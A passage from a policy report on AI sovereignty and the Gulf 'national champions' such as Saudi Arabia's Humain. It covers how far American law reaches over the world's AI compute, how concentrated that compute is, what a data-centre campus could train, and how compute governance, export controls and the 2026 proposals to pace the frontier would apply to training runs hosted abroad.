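American companies operate relatively few projects but the most expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. The share of world compute within reach of American law, through either the site or the operator, is then

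0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%.

The 76% estimate treats investment as a measure of compute and counts every project without a known operator as beyond American reach. If American companies operated all of those projects, the share would rise to about 93%. That is unlikely, because the researchers began with a list of 26 well-known operators, only four of which were neither American nor Chinese, and so were more likely to miss a small local company than a large American one such as Microsoft. Chinese projects are also hard to find in public sources, so even 76% could be too high.

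The wording of the search question, which included "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, may also have affected the sample. The data predate Humain and the large Gulf deals of 2025. Those deals could raise or lower the figures, because Humain will run some sites itself, while OpenAI and Oracle will manage Stargate UAE.

In the Hawkins study, only 26 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the 87 American-run regions must be abroad. That is 58% of the 106 foreign regions with AI chips, close to the 56% of AI project value in the Richardson study. The methods differ enough that the agreement is partly luck, but both studies suggest that American firms operate about half or more of the AI capacity abroad. For cloud computing generally, the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of exports.

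Chip dependence is greater still. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find information on the GPUs used American designs.

### Spares, local operators and contracts

Stockpiling is the obvious protection against a chip ban. To keep the 27,000 chips in Humain's October plan at full strength for three years, with the same 5% failure rate, Humain would need

27,000 × 0.05 × 3 ≈ 4,050 spares,

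which would cost about $200 million at the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier. The spares would earn nothing and would age in the warehouse. They would probably also count towards the number of chips Washington allows Humain to buy. A government might reasonably pay for spares at a site that supports hospitals or the army, but few commercial tenants would.

Local operators remove two of the five problems: foreign control of cloud management and exposure to another country's data laws. Europe has companies that could fill this role, and a study published by Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung examines 19 that specialise in AI cloud services. The study also finds that developers train models on public European supercomputers and then hand them to American hyperscalers to run. Europe therefore pays for the training but depends on American companies again for inference.

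According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would define four levels of sovereignty, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure. Richardson and colleagues warn governments to weigh legal control against performance. They found that 12% of the projects in their dataset had already suffered serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers.

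CSIS argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. The June order partly supports this, since it affected models but left cloud services running. But a foreign cloud operator could obstruct a country that wanted to fall back on an open-weight model.

Contracts can make a supplier's exit more orderly. They can require notice before a service ends, data in a format that another provider can use, and "step-in rights", which let the customer's staff take over the servers if the operator leaves. But contracts cannot override the supplier's home law. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, even though it disagreed with it. A contract could also require the developer to leave a copy of the model's weights with a third party for release in a crisis. Under an order like the one in June, however, giving that copy to a foreign government would require a US licence.

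Agreements between governments could do more, because they would bind the state that issues the order. Proposals of this kind include the G7's "trusted partner" idea and the German Marshall Fund's plan for a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls. Shamir suggests that Europe build bargaining power by hosting data centres that American developers need. A reader of his article objected that control depends on the company, not the location of the data centre, so Europe could host all of a developer's servers and still lose access to the model. Hosting would not give Europe a legal right to the model, but it would make a cut-off more expensive for the American company, which might then lobby harder against one in Washington.

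### Access to many models, or one of one's own

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, argues against building national rivals to ChatGPT and Claude. Leading models lose their advantage within months, so a country could spend tens of billions of dollars and still find its model out of date. Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, recommends that countries learn to test, combine and switch between many models. A government that can easily replace a supplier is much less vulnerable to a threat to withdraw any single model.

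Ito's company has developed methods for making several models work together, so it could benefit from such a policy. The advice is still sound for a dispute with one developer. In June a European company that had prepared for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could have moved its work to GPT-5.5.

Using several AI developers protects a country less when they all answer to the same government. In June, after restricting Anthropic's advanced models, Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). For several days at the end of the month, most foreign customers could use neither company's newest model.

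A simple calculation shows the problem. Let *q* be the chance in a given year that a government restricts all its developers at once, and *p* the chance that any one supplier fails the customer for its own reasons. With *n* suppliers from the same country, the chance of losing all of them is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk shared by all of a country's suppliers (*q*) is 5% and each supplier's own risk (*p*) is 10%. A customer with one supplier then has a 14.5% chance of being left without a model. A second supplier from the same country cuts this to 6%, and a third to 5.1%. These probabilities are invented, but in every case, adding suppliers from the same country can't reduce the chance below the risk they share. If the customer instead has two suppliers from different countries, with the same but independent risks, the chance is about 2.1%. For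 the strongest models, the second country would usually be China, which has proposed export controls of its own.

Open-weight models avoid much of this difficulty. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that countries seeking independence will build on Chinese code. A government would still need to check such a model for security flaws and political bias, so Ito's advice to build up independent testing matters whichever models a country chooses. The government would also have to accept a weaker model and the chance that the next version will not be open.

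Hosting a model is much cheaper than training one. At the same assumed price per chip, an eight-chip server that can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $400,000. A hundred of these servers would cost around $40 million and need less than 2 megawatts before cooling. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country needs a small reserve of compute under its own control, preferably pooled with others, to make its dependence reversible. Without that fallback, the owner of the compute it relies on can ignore its rules. A government with such a reserve could follow Ito's advice for everyday work.

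## Whether national champions spread frontier AI capacity

A country has frontier AI capacity when it has enough compute, and enough say over its use, to train and serve models near the best of their time. A hundred eight-chip servers would let a government keep running someone else's model during a dispute, but would not give it frontier capacity. The United States and China have nearly all of that capacity today. Champions such as Humain would spread it if they gave other countries a lasting share, but how large that share looks depends on what one counts.

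### Shares of world compute

Researchers measure the combined capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where the world's AI compute has gone since 2022. It estimates that 72% has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to all other countries combined.

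Ownership is just as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of total compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figures draw on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates, and count the companies' chips wherever they are located. The five companies' share rose while governments were starting sovereign AI projects at a record pace, but this is weak evidence about the Gulf champions, because their American chips had barely begun to arrive.

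The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use from power capacity, financial filings and studies of large data centres. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide, so these five used roughly 38%. Much of the rest probably went to recommender systems, smaller developers and open-weight models.

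China's share of AI compute is the least certain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, puts it at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Those figures rely on Epoch AI's ownership data, which left out smuggled chips when first published. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute.

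Training is more concentrated than hardware. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of models in Epoch AI's database by the developer's country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database covers only notable models, but the many small national models it misses would add little compute.

Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a national champion's purchases grow more slowly, its share of the total will shrink even as it adds capacity.

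### Compute North, South and Desert

The best-known map of AI compute, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), predates the champions' building boom. It lists the cloud regions that six large American and Chinese providers offered in October 2023 and the Nvidia GPUs customers could rent in each. The providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions had GPUs. The paper calls countries with chips suited to training "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running models "Compute South", and those with no AI chips in these clouds "Compute Desert".

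The table applies those labels to their country data, using Nvidia's A100 chip from 2020 as the dividing line.

| Group | Chips on offer in October 2023 | Countries and territories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, France, India |
| Compute South | Only the V100, from 2017 | 13 | Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Malaysia |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | UAE, Norway, Nigeria |

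The study shares the main weaknesses of Hawkins and colleagues' later census. It counted regions instead of chips, for example, which put China ahead of the United States by 27 to 22. It also omitted Google's own AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts to fill some of these gaps, but none could or would say how many GPUs each region held.

The UAE is classed in the Desert, even though an Abu Dhabi institute had released Falcon 180B a month earlier after training it on Amazon's cloud. The classification is therefore also limited because a country with money and researchers could train a large model without hosting the chips.

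One explanation from the interviews is that few cloud customers train advanced models and most of those who did were in the United States, so providers put their newest chips there, and the large clusters then attracted more developers. A champion that signs an American tenant is trying to enter this cycle by bringing in the demand first.

More countries can train a respectable model than in 2023, but the distance to the largest American clusters has probably grown. In the later census, 24 countries had infrastructure for training, though it covered three more providers. Abu Dhabi now has finished buildings for about 87,000 chips. The American build-out has grown even faster. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) counted 5.8 gigawatts of data centres that companies had announced for the whole United States over the next three years. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026)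 announced financial support for a single campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to use 8 gigawatts.

### Four counts of the same megawatts

Humain's 84-megawatt expansion can count as entirely Saudi, entirely American or a mixture. The larger Gulf plans are ambiguous in the same way. Europe 2031 lists very large announced projects totalling 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia.

| Counted by | Humain's 84 MW | Announced Gulf total, 8.5 GW |
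|---|---|---|
| Site | Saudi Arabia, 84 | UAE 5, Saudi Arabia 3.5 |
| Owner of the data centre | Saudi Arabia, 84 | Mostly Gulf companies, unless G42 sells a majority stake |
| Chip vendor | United States, 84 | United States, nearly all |
| Customer | United States 50, Humain's cloud 34 | United States about 6.1, Gulf companies about 2.4 |

The customer figures for the Gulf total are extrapolated, assuming that G42's agreed fifth of the UAE's chip imports applies to the 5 gigawatts there and that the 60% American share in Humain's October plan applies to Saudi Arabia's 3.5 gigawatts. Actual contracts could differ a great deal.

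Humain's additional chip suppliers are also American, so including them does not change the count of compute by vendor's country. Fortune reported that Humain had agreed to deploy 500 megawatts of AMD chips and 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's, and had a partnership with the start-up Groq.

Counting by customer also has a weakness, because a customer may rent the chips to someone else. Half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon would count as Dutch because Nebius is based in Amsterdam, but Microsoft and Meta are among Nebius's largest clients. Humain's cloud could also serve foreign users, so Saudi users would get at most 34 megawatts from the October plan.

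For data centres in the United States, the four counts mostly agree. World capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to Europe 2031, and a 70% US share would be 21 gigawatts. The counts could differ for a few projects. Humain is working with the American company Global AI on a campus in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN partners with Global AI for US data infrastructure*. If Humain owned part of it, the count by owner would assign some compute under American jurisdiction to Saudi Arabia.

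The Gulf's 8.5 gigawatts look substantial compared with those 21, but the projects will take years. Europe 2031 forecasts that world capacity will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with a little under 70% of it American. If the Gulf companies finished everything by then, their countries would host 2.3% of the total, and the companies would decide how to use about 0.6%. The forecast may well be too high, since it depends on chip factories continuing to expand. If world capacity reached only half that level, the Gulf would still host less than 5%.

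### What 27,000 chips could train

Humain's expansion is small by these standards, but large enough for a serious training run. At 40% of its top speed, as assumed earlier, a Blackwell Ultra chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. For 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in both California's law and China's draft export controls, all 27,000 chips would need

10<sup>26</sup> / (27,000 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

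or about 43 days.

Without the American customer's 50 megawatts, Humain would have 40% of the power. With 40% of the chips, the run would take about 106 days. Humain would probably have slightly more chips than that, around 12,000, because its share includes all the Blackwell Ultras, which use less power each. That would cut the time to 96 days. At the $1.14 an hour calculated earlier for a chip in constant use, the chip time would cost about $32 million, roughly 1% of what Humain put into xAI.

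These times are probably too long, because Vera Rubin chips are much faster than Blackwell Ultras. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects that a Microsoft site in Texas will have 1.48 million H100-equivalents on 672 megawatts in late 2027, or about 2,200 per megawatt. At that density, each of Humain's Vera Rubins would equal about seven H100s. The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, which developers can use for much of a training run if they manage the loss of precision. A run that used it fully might reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations on all 27,000 chips in under two weeks. However, Humain will install two generations of chips months apart, and combining them in one run would be awkward.

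A leading model can take less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that level. Some of these advanced the frontier. The UAE's K2-V2 took about a twentieth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### What the final run leaves out

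A final training run uses a small part of a frontier developer's compute. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, the chips OpenAI used in December 2025 could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 40 hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. Half of those December chips, running at the same speed for a year, could do about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, a hundred times as many as the training run that would occupy Humain's share for three months.

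Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developers test model designs, data mixtures and training methods on a smaller scale, and discard most of them. A newcomer can copy what others have published, as many did with DeepSeek's methods, but has to rediscover the rest through its own experiments.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. This suggests that Anthropic can train a leading model with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure he gives, only because it has spent years and a great deal of compute improving its methods. If those methods were three times as efficient as Humain's, Humain would need 288 days to match a run that Anthropic could finish in 96 on the same chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

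Data and staff are harder to buy than chips. Developers need large quantities of text, code and worked problems, along with expert feedback on the model's answers. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, who bring in revenue and show where the models fail. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but the number of researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017. National champions could recruit some of the people who no longer go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into research and engineering, which includes setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. AI agents can now do more of the engineering, which helps a company with money but few engineers, though leading developers can use their own newest models before anyone else.

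Finally, a champion has to serve customers, and a long training run takes chips away from them. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reports that Humain's own cloud had only 1.1 megawatts in September 2026. That is enough for about 480 Blackwell Ultra chips. Its users include the Saudi commerce ministry, which uses AI for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports that more than 90% of the capacity was in use and that Humain plans to reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027. The existing 1.1 megawatts and the 34 in the October plan add up to about that much. So the chips for a 96-day run appear to be the same ones Humain plans to rent out, and it would have to turn customers away to train on all of them.

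### New centres, or a longer American reach

Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, says Saudi Arabia is becoming the "third pillar" of the world's AI infrastructure. The best argument for his view is that buildings, substations and fibre last much longer than the chips or the leases. A foreign tenant pays for the durable parts. When it leaves, or when the next building opens, the host country can give the space to its own developers, who would otherwise wait years for power.

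Taiwan offers a precedent. Its government helped found TSMC in 1987 to make chips that other companies, many of them American, had designed. TSMC learned to do what its customers could not by serving foreign companies, and those customers now depend on it. Hosting compute could also give a country leverage long before its champion trains a leading model. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments "will think twice" about cutting off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's compute.

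The comparison with TSMC is weaker than it looks, because TSMC's manufacturing skill took decades to build and is very hard to copy, whereas many companies can install and run Nvidia's chips. Quick access to power is scarce now but will become less valuable if American utilities catch up. The Gulf's announced projects would amount to a few per cent of world compute, so American developers could replace them at some cost.

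Critics of the "third pillar" view can cite announcements by the champions and their partners. Humain's November 2025 release, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, says the 500-megawatt Saudi site "will expand xAI's supercluster footprint". Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) describes Humain as an "AWS Solution Provider", a partner that resells Amazon's cloud services. In the critics' view, Gulf states provide long-lived capital and accept the risk of war damage, while American companies gain sites, electricity and customers without financing the buildings. The funds that own 80% of Meta's Louisiana campus have a similar role and are not considered a new centre of AI capacity.

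The chip shortage strengthens this argument. CNAS (2026) found in May that chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI compute, because new factories take years to build. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a new Saudi data centre mostly redirects chips and adds few to the world's total. If an American developer has chips on order but no electricity for them at home, a site in Riyadh lets it use them sooner. The champion's data centre then increases the compute available to a company already at the frontier.

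But an American tenant in the Gulf also has to pay rent, accept a second government's jurisdiction and put expensive equipment within range of Iranian drones. The argument also doesn't fit France or South Korea, where domestic developers have learned to build large models with far fewer chips than the Gulf plans to install. In the Gulf, the evidence so far favours the critics, since the largest blocks of capacity are for foreign tenants and the local models have fallen further behind the frontier since Falcon 180B.

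Better evidence should arrive over the next few years.

| What to watch | If champions become new centres | If they extend American firms' reach | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each new site for domestic users | It rises from one site to the next | It stays at whatever foreign tenants leave | At most 34 of 84 MW in Humain's October plan |
| Models trained at home | They stay within months of the leaders | They fall further behind, or the champion stops training | Mistral is near the best open-weight models; Gulf developers are not |
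| Space that a foreign tenant gives up | Domestic developers take it over | Another American company moves in | No large Gulf lease has run its course |
| Research compute | The champion reserves chips for experiments | It rents out nearly everything | Neither Humain nor G42 has published a reserved share |

Lease terms would settle some of this sooner, especially any clause that lets the host reclaim capacity or gives the tenant first refusal on the next building. An earlier sign may come in the summer of 2027. EconoTimes gives July or August as the target for Humain's own 20 megawatts, a month or two after the American customer's 50 megawatts. If Nvidia delivers fewer Vera Rubin chips than planned, Humain will have to choose which block to fill first, unless its contract with the customer already sets the order.

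## What national champions mean for the governance of frontier AI

National champions may never host more than a few per cent of the world's AI compute, but a single site in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could be large enough to train a frontier model. Most firms that train such models are American or Chinese, and the American and Chinese governments are best placed to supervise them. Supervising a training run in the Gulf would depend largely on compute governance, the use of control over chips and data centres to make AI developers follow rules.

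### Why chips are easier to control than models

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost once it is public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are physical objects, and two people cannot use the same one at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for compute governance on this difference.

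They argue that large-scale AI is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the size class of the largest cloud sites, existed in 2023. Regulators can also count chips and look up their speed, and whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. So few companies make advanced chips that an international registry could record each one when it leaves the factory and at each resale.

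Sastry and colleagues also discuss more intrusive measures, such as limiting the connections between chips so that nobody can join them into a large training cluster, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The 19 authors disagree about which measures would be desirable.

### What data-centre operators could do

Governments already make private companies help enforce the law. Banks check their customers' identities, keep records and block suspicious payments, and airlines do much the same with passengers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar role for compute providers, who would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules.

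Billing records would be enough to clear most customers. If a customer rents 15,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, each with a top speed of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, the shortest time in which it could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations is

10<sup>26</sup> / (15,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or 31 days. At 8-bit precision it would be about half that. An operator can therefore rule out anyone who rented fewer chips for less time, without looking at any data. For the remaining customers it can look at how they use the hardware. Training usually keeps all the chips busy together, with heavy traffic between them, while inference rises and falls with users' requests.

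Operators cannot see everything a regulator might want to know. Heim and colleagues say that an operator would need access to a customer's code and data to check what data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 began to give American cloud companies some of these duties. They were to identify foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access brings back a narrow version of the duties by requiring data centres to find out whether their large customers are Chinese.

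The scheme works less well when the operator and the developer are the same company, because that company would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would count a company's use of its own chips so that companies without outside customers could not escape the rules.

### Where compute governance is weak

Training methods keep getting more efficient. If they improve threefold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take a ninth as many in two years. To train it in 43 days, a developer would then need about 3,000 Blackwell Ultra chips instead of 27,000, and 7 megawatts instead of 62. A fixed compute threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was meant for. This may already be happening, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they would then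 have to oversee many more developers.

Inference is harder to supervise than training because one person can do harm with a model running on very few chips. The two are also becoming harder to tell apart. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers for a grader to score, which can look to an operator like a service answering customers.

Open weights are even harder to control, because a copy can run on a private server without a cloud company's involvement. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance does little about small deployments, especially of models whose weights are available, and that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. They would still exempt small-scale computing, mainly to protect privacy.

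These weaknesses matter less for the large training runs and services that the Gulf campuses could host.

### An American developer trains a model in Riyadh

Suppose a Californian company rents 50 megawatts from Humain and trains a model with slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Four sources of authority apply to the run. Humain has not published the terms of its chip licence or contracts, so the two rows on them describe what such documents could contain.

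| Authority | Could it require a report? | Could it allow an inspection? | Could it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law | California can require risk and incident reports; there is no general federal duty | Of the developer's American offices; in Riyadh only with Saudi consent | Probably, through export controls on the developer's technology |
| Saudi law | Yes, if the kingdom adopts such a rule | Yes, but encryption could hide the work | Yes, by ordering Humain to cut the power |
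| Chip licence | Yes, on where the chips are and who uses them | Yes, if the conditions say so and Saudi Arabia agrees | Not directly, though BIS can punish a breach and withhold more chips |
| Contract | Yes, if Humain negotiated for it | Yes, within agreed limits | Yes, if the tenant breaks the terms |

California's law applies according to the amount of computation used in training, so a Californian developer should not be able to avoid it by training abroad. No federal statute requires a report on a training run, and the voluntary federal framework covers models nearly ready for release. But sending unpublished code or model weights to Riyadh is an export. BIS could require a licence, as Washington did for two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the developer would then have to stop or break the law.

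Saudi Arabia has the most direct power because it controls the site and owns most of Humain. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026) reports that the Saudi Data and AI Authority considers an AI system's developer and operator responsible for harm. That helps to assign blame afterwards, but the kingdom does not appear to have a law on frontier training comparable to California's. Saudi officials could stop the training run faster than anyone else, but from outside they could tell only that the cluster was busy. If the draft Global AI Hub Law passed and the site became a data embassy, they might also have to leave some decisions to American authorities.

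Who runs the servers also matters. If an American cloud company operated them for the tenant, the US government would have authority over both. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would still have to negotiate its claims to that authority with the host country, as it has in disputes over data held abroad.

The European Union would also have some influence if the developer wanted to sell the model there. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, wherever the chips are. The Commission can demand information, test the model and restrict its sale, but it could not stop the training in Riyadh.

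### Humain trains its own model

Outside supervision would be weaker if Humain did the training itself. California's law would probably not apply unless Humain did business there, and there would be no contract with a tenant. The Saudi state could still require a report, inspect the site and stop the training run. But the crown prince chairs Humain, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority originally developed Humain's Allam model, so a Saudi official who thought a run was dangerous would have to object to his own government's project.

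That leaves the chip licence as the main outside check. BIS could make further shipments conditional on reports about large training runs or on visits by independent evaluators.

Even this check is weaker for G42, because the rule that exempts it from licences until April 2027 sets no conditions on training. If G42 becomes an American company to keep that exemption, it will also be subject to American law as a developer, which would make G42 easier for outsiders to supervise.

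By contrast, if training Mistral Large 4 took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as estimated earlier, the model is above the EU's threshold. Its regulator is the Commission, which is not part of the French state that lends to Mistral and buys from it. A champion can therefore have outside supervision that does not depend on an American licence.

### Whether more hosts make limits harder to agree

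Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because otherwise AI work could move to places with weaker oversight. National champions have a financial reason to offer such places, because they need large tenants in order to borrow, and a promise of light regulation costs less than a discount on the rent.

The problem grows as more countries host frontier AI. If each of two countries has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreed limit, the chance that both do is about 90%. With ten countries, the chance that all do falls to about 60%. This assumes that their decisions are independent, which is unlikely, since one country's breach would encourage others.

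Clancy and Naugle describe how such a breakdown could become an arms race. Once governments judge their own AI against a rival's, each has a reason to build faster and to damage the other's supply of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. Their model is a diagram of hypothesised causes that they have not yet turned into a simulation. Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres fit part of the model, although they came during a war that was not about AI.

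But nearly all the new hosts use American chips, so the American government alone could impose a common limit on most of them. Richardson and colleagues regard export controls as America's most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, followed by its authority over American operators. On this view, the number of hosts matters little as long as they all need licences from Washington.

This argument holds only while hosts need new American chips and believe that the conditions are about safety. The June order damaged that belief. Stanford FSI found that foreign governments reacted mainly to Washington's "kill switch" and much less to what Anthropic's models could do. BIS has also used chip approvals to reward investment and military cooperation, so a Saudi minister could reasonably suspect that a new safety condition was another bargaining tool. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance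 could centralise power and encourage buyers to evade controls or find other suppliers.

A third view is that more hosts would give more countries a voice in how the technology develops. A government with frontier models on its territory can ask for test results and close the site if it does not get them. But Stanford FSI also found that debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers rarely deal with catastrophic risks. Governments worry more about dependence, market concentration and foreign companies extracting value from their economies. New hosts may therefore use their influence to seek better access to models rather than slower development.

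Countries without large data centres can also take public positions on frontier AI. Kenya and Moldova signed an international call for control of frontier models in September 2026, while Saudi Arabia and South Korea were not on the first list of signatories. Hosting compute mostly adds the ability to enforce an agreement, since only the host country can close a site on its territory.

### Surveillance and repression in host countries

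In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the risk that undemocratic governments could seize data centres that foreign companies had built in their countries and use the AI inside for their own ends. He worried less about this than about China, which develops its own frontier models.

The past conduct of Gulf governments supports this concern. In 2022 a Saudi appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over her activity on Twitter. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. In 2019 The New York Times reported that ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, was a spying tool for the UAE government. The app's makers denied this.

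AI could make this kind of monitoring much cheaper. Suppose each of Saudi Arabia's roughly 35 million residents writes 50 messages a day, averaging 20 tokens. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters would need

(3.5 × 10<sup>7</sup>) × 50 × 20 × 2 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a day.

A Blackwell Ultra chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day, so 24 chips, which would fit in three servers, could read everything. Even if detailed instructions made the job ten times as large, 30 servers would be enough.

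Refusing to build large campuses in the Gulf would therefore not prevent mass monitoring of text, because a government could use a downloaded model. Its main obstacle would be getting the messages. A large campus would help more with analyzing video, hacking, or selling surveillance services to other governments.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in 2025 that turning the Gulf states away would push them towards China. An American developer that keeps its model's weights can forbid surveillance and close the accounts of those who attempt it, which is impossible once a government has downloaded an open-weight model. But this protection depends on the developer being willing to refuse the government it rents data centres from, which may also be an investor.

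Democracies can misuse AI too, but Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon in court. A company or dissident opposing the Saudi government could hardly count on that remedy.

### How the 2026 proposals apply to champions

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that democratic governments and industry together control the pace. It also recommends that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

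Amodei followed this in November with five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks for risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on the use of AI to build stronger AI, and a government role in setting the pace. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

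A law like this would fill the largest gap in the Riyadh example by giving federal officials a direct way to stop an American developer's training run. To be effective, it would have to cover the company's training runs abroad. Otherwise, Humain could advertise Saudi Arabia as a place to train during the waiting period.

The waiting period would not bind Humain or Mistral as developers, nor any Chinese company. It is almost as long as the best American models' lead over the best open-weight model, which was 93 days on one index in December. A champion could download a Chinese model and catch up during the wait, though Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American models to learn from. Amodei proposes to address this with export controls and talks with Beijing.

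The plan gives Gulf governments no particular role. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Gulf monarchies are not democracies, yet American companies are building there, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in Anthropic.

Others object to the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not want the industry to police itself. A law with independent enforcement would partly meet his objection, but such a law is some way off. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress and that its prospects could improve when Democrats take control in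 January 2027.

### Which champion states have signed

One of two joint statements by governments, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carried the names of leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission when it appeared on 21 September. The leaders want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

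The second statement, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments and ten companies signed it at the start. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for non-sensitive results.

| Country | September call, first signatories | Paris Call, first signatories | Companies from the country on the Paris list |
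|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | None |
| UAE | Yes | No | None |
| France | No | Yes | Mistral |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Cohere |
| Britain | No | No | Synthesia |
| Japan | No | No | Sakana AI |
| South Korea | No | No | None |
| India | No | No | None |

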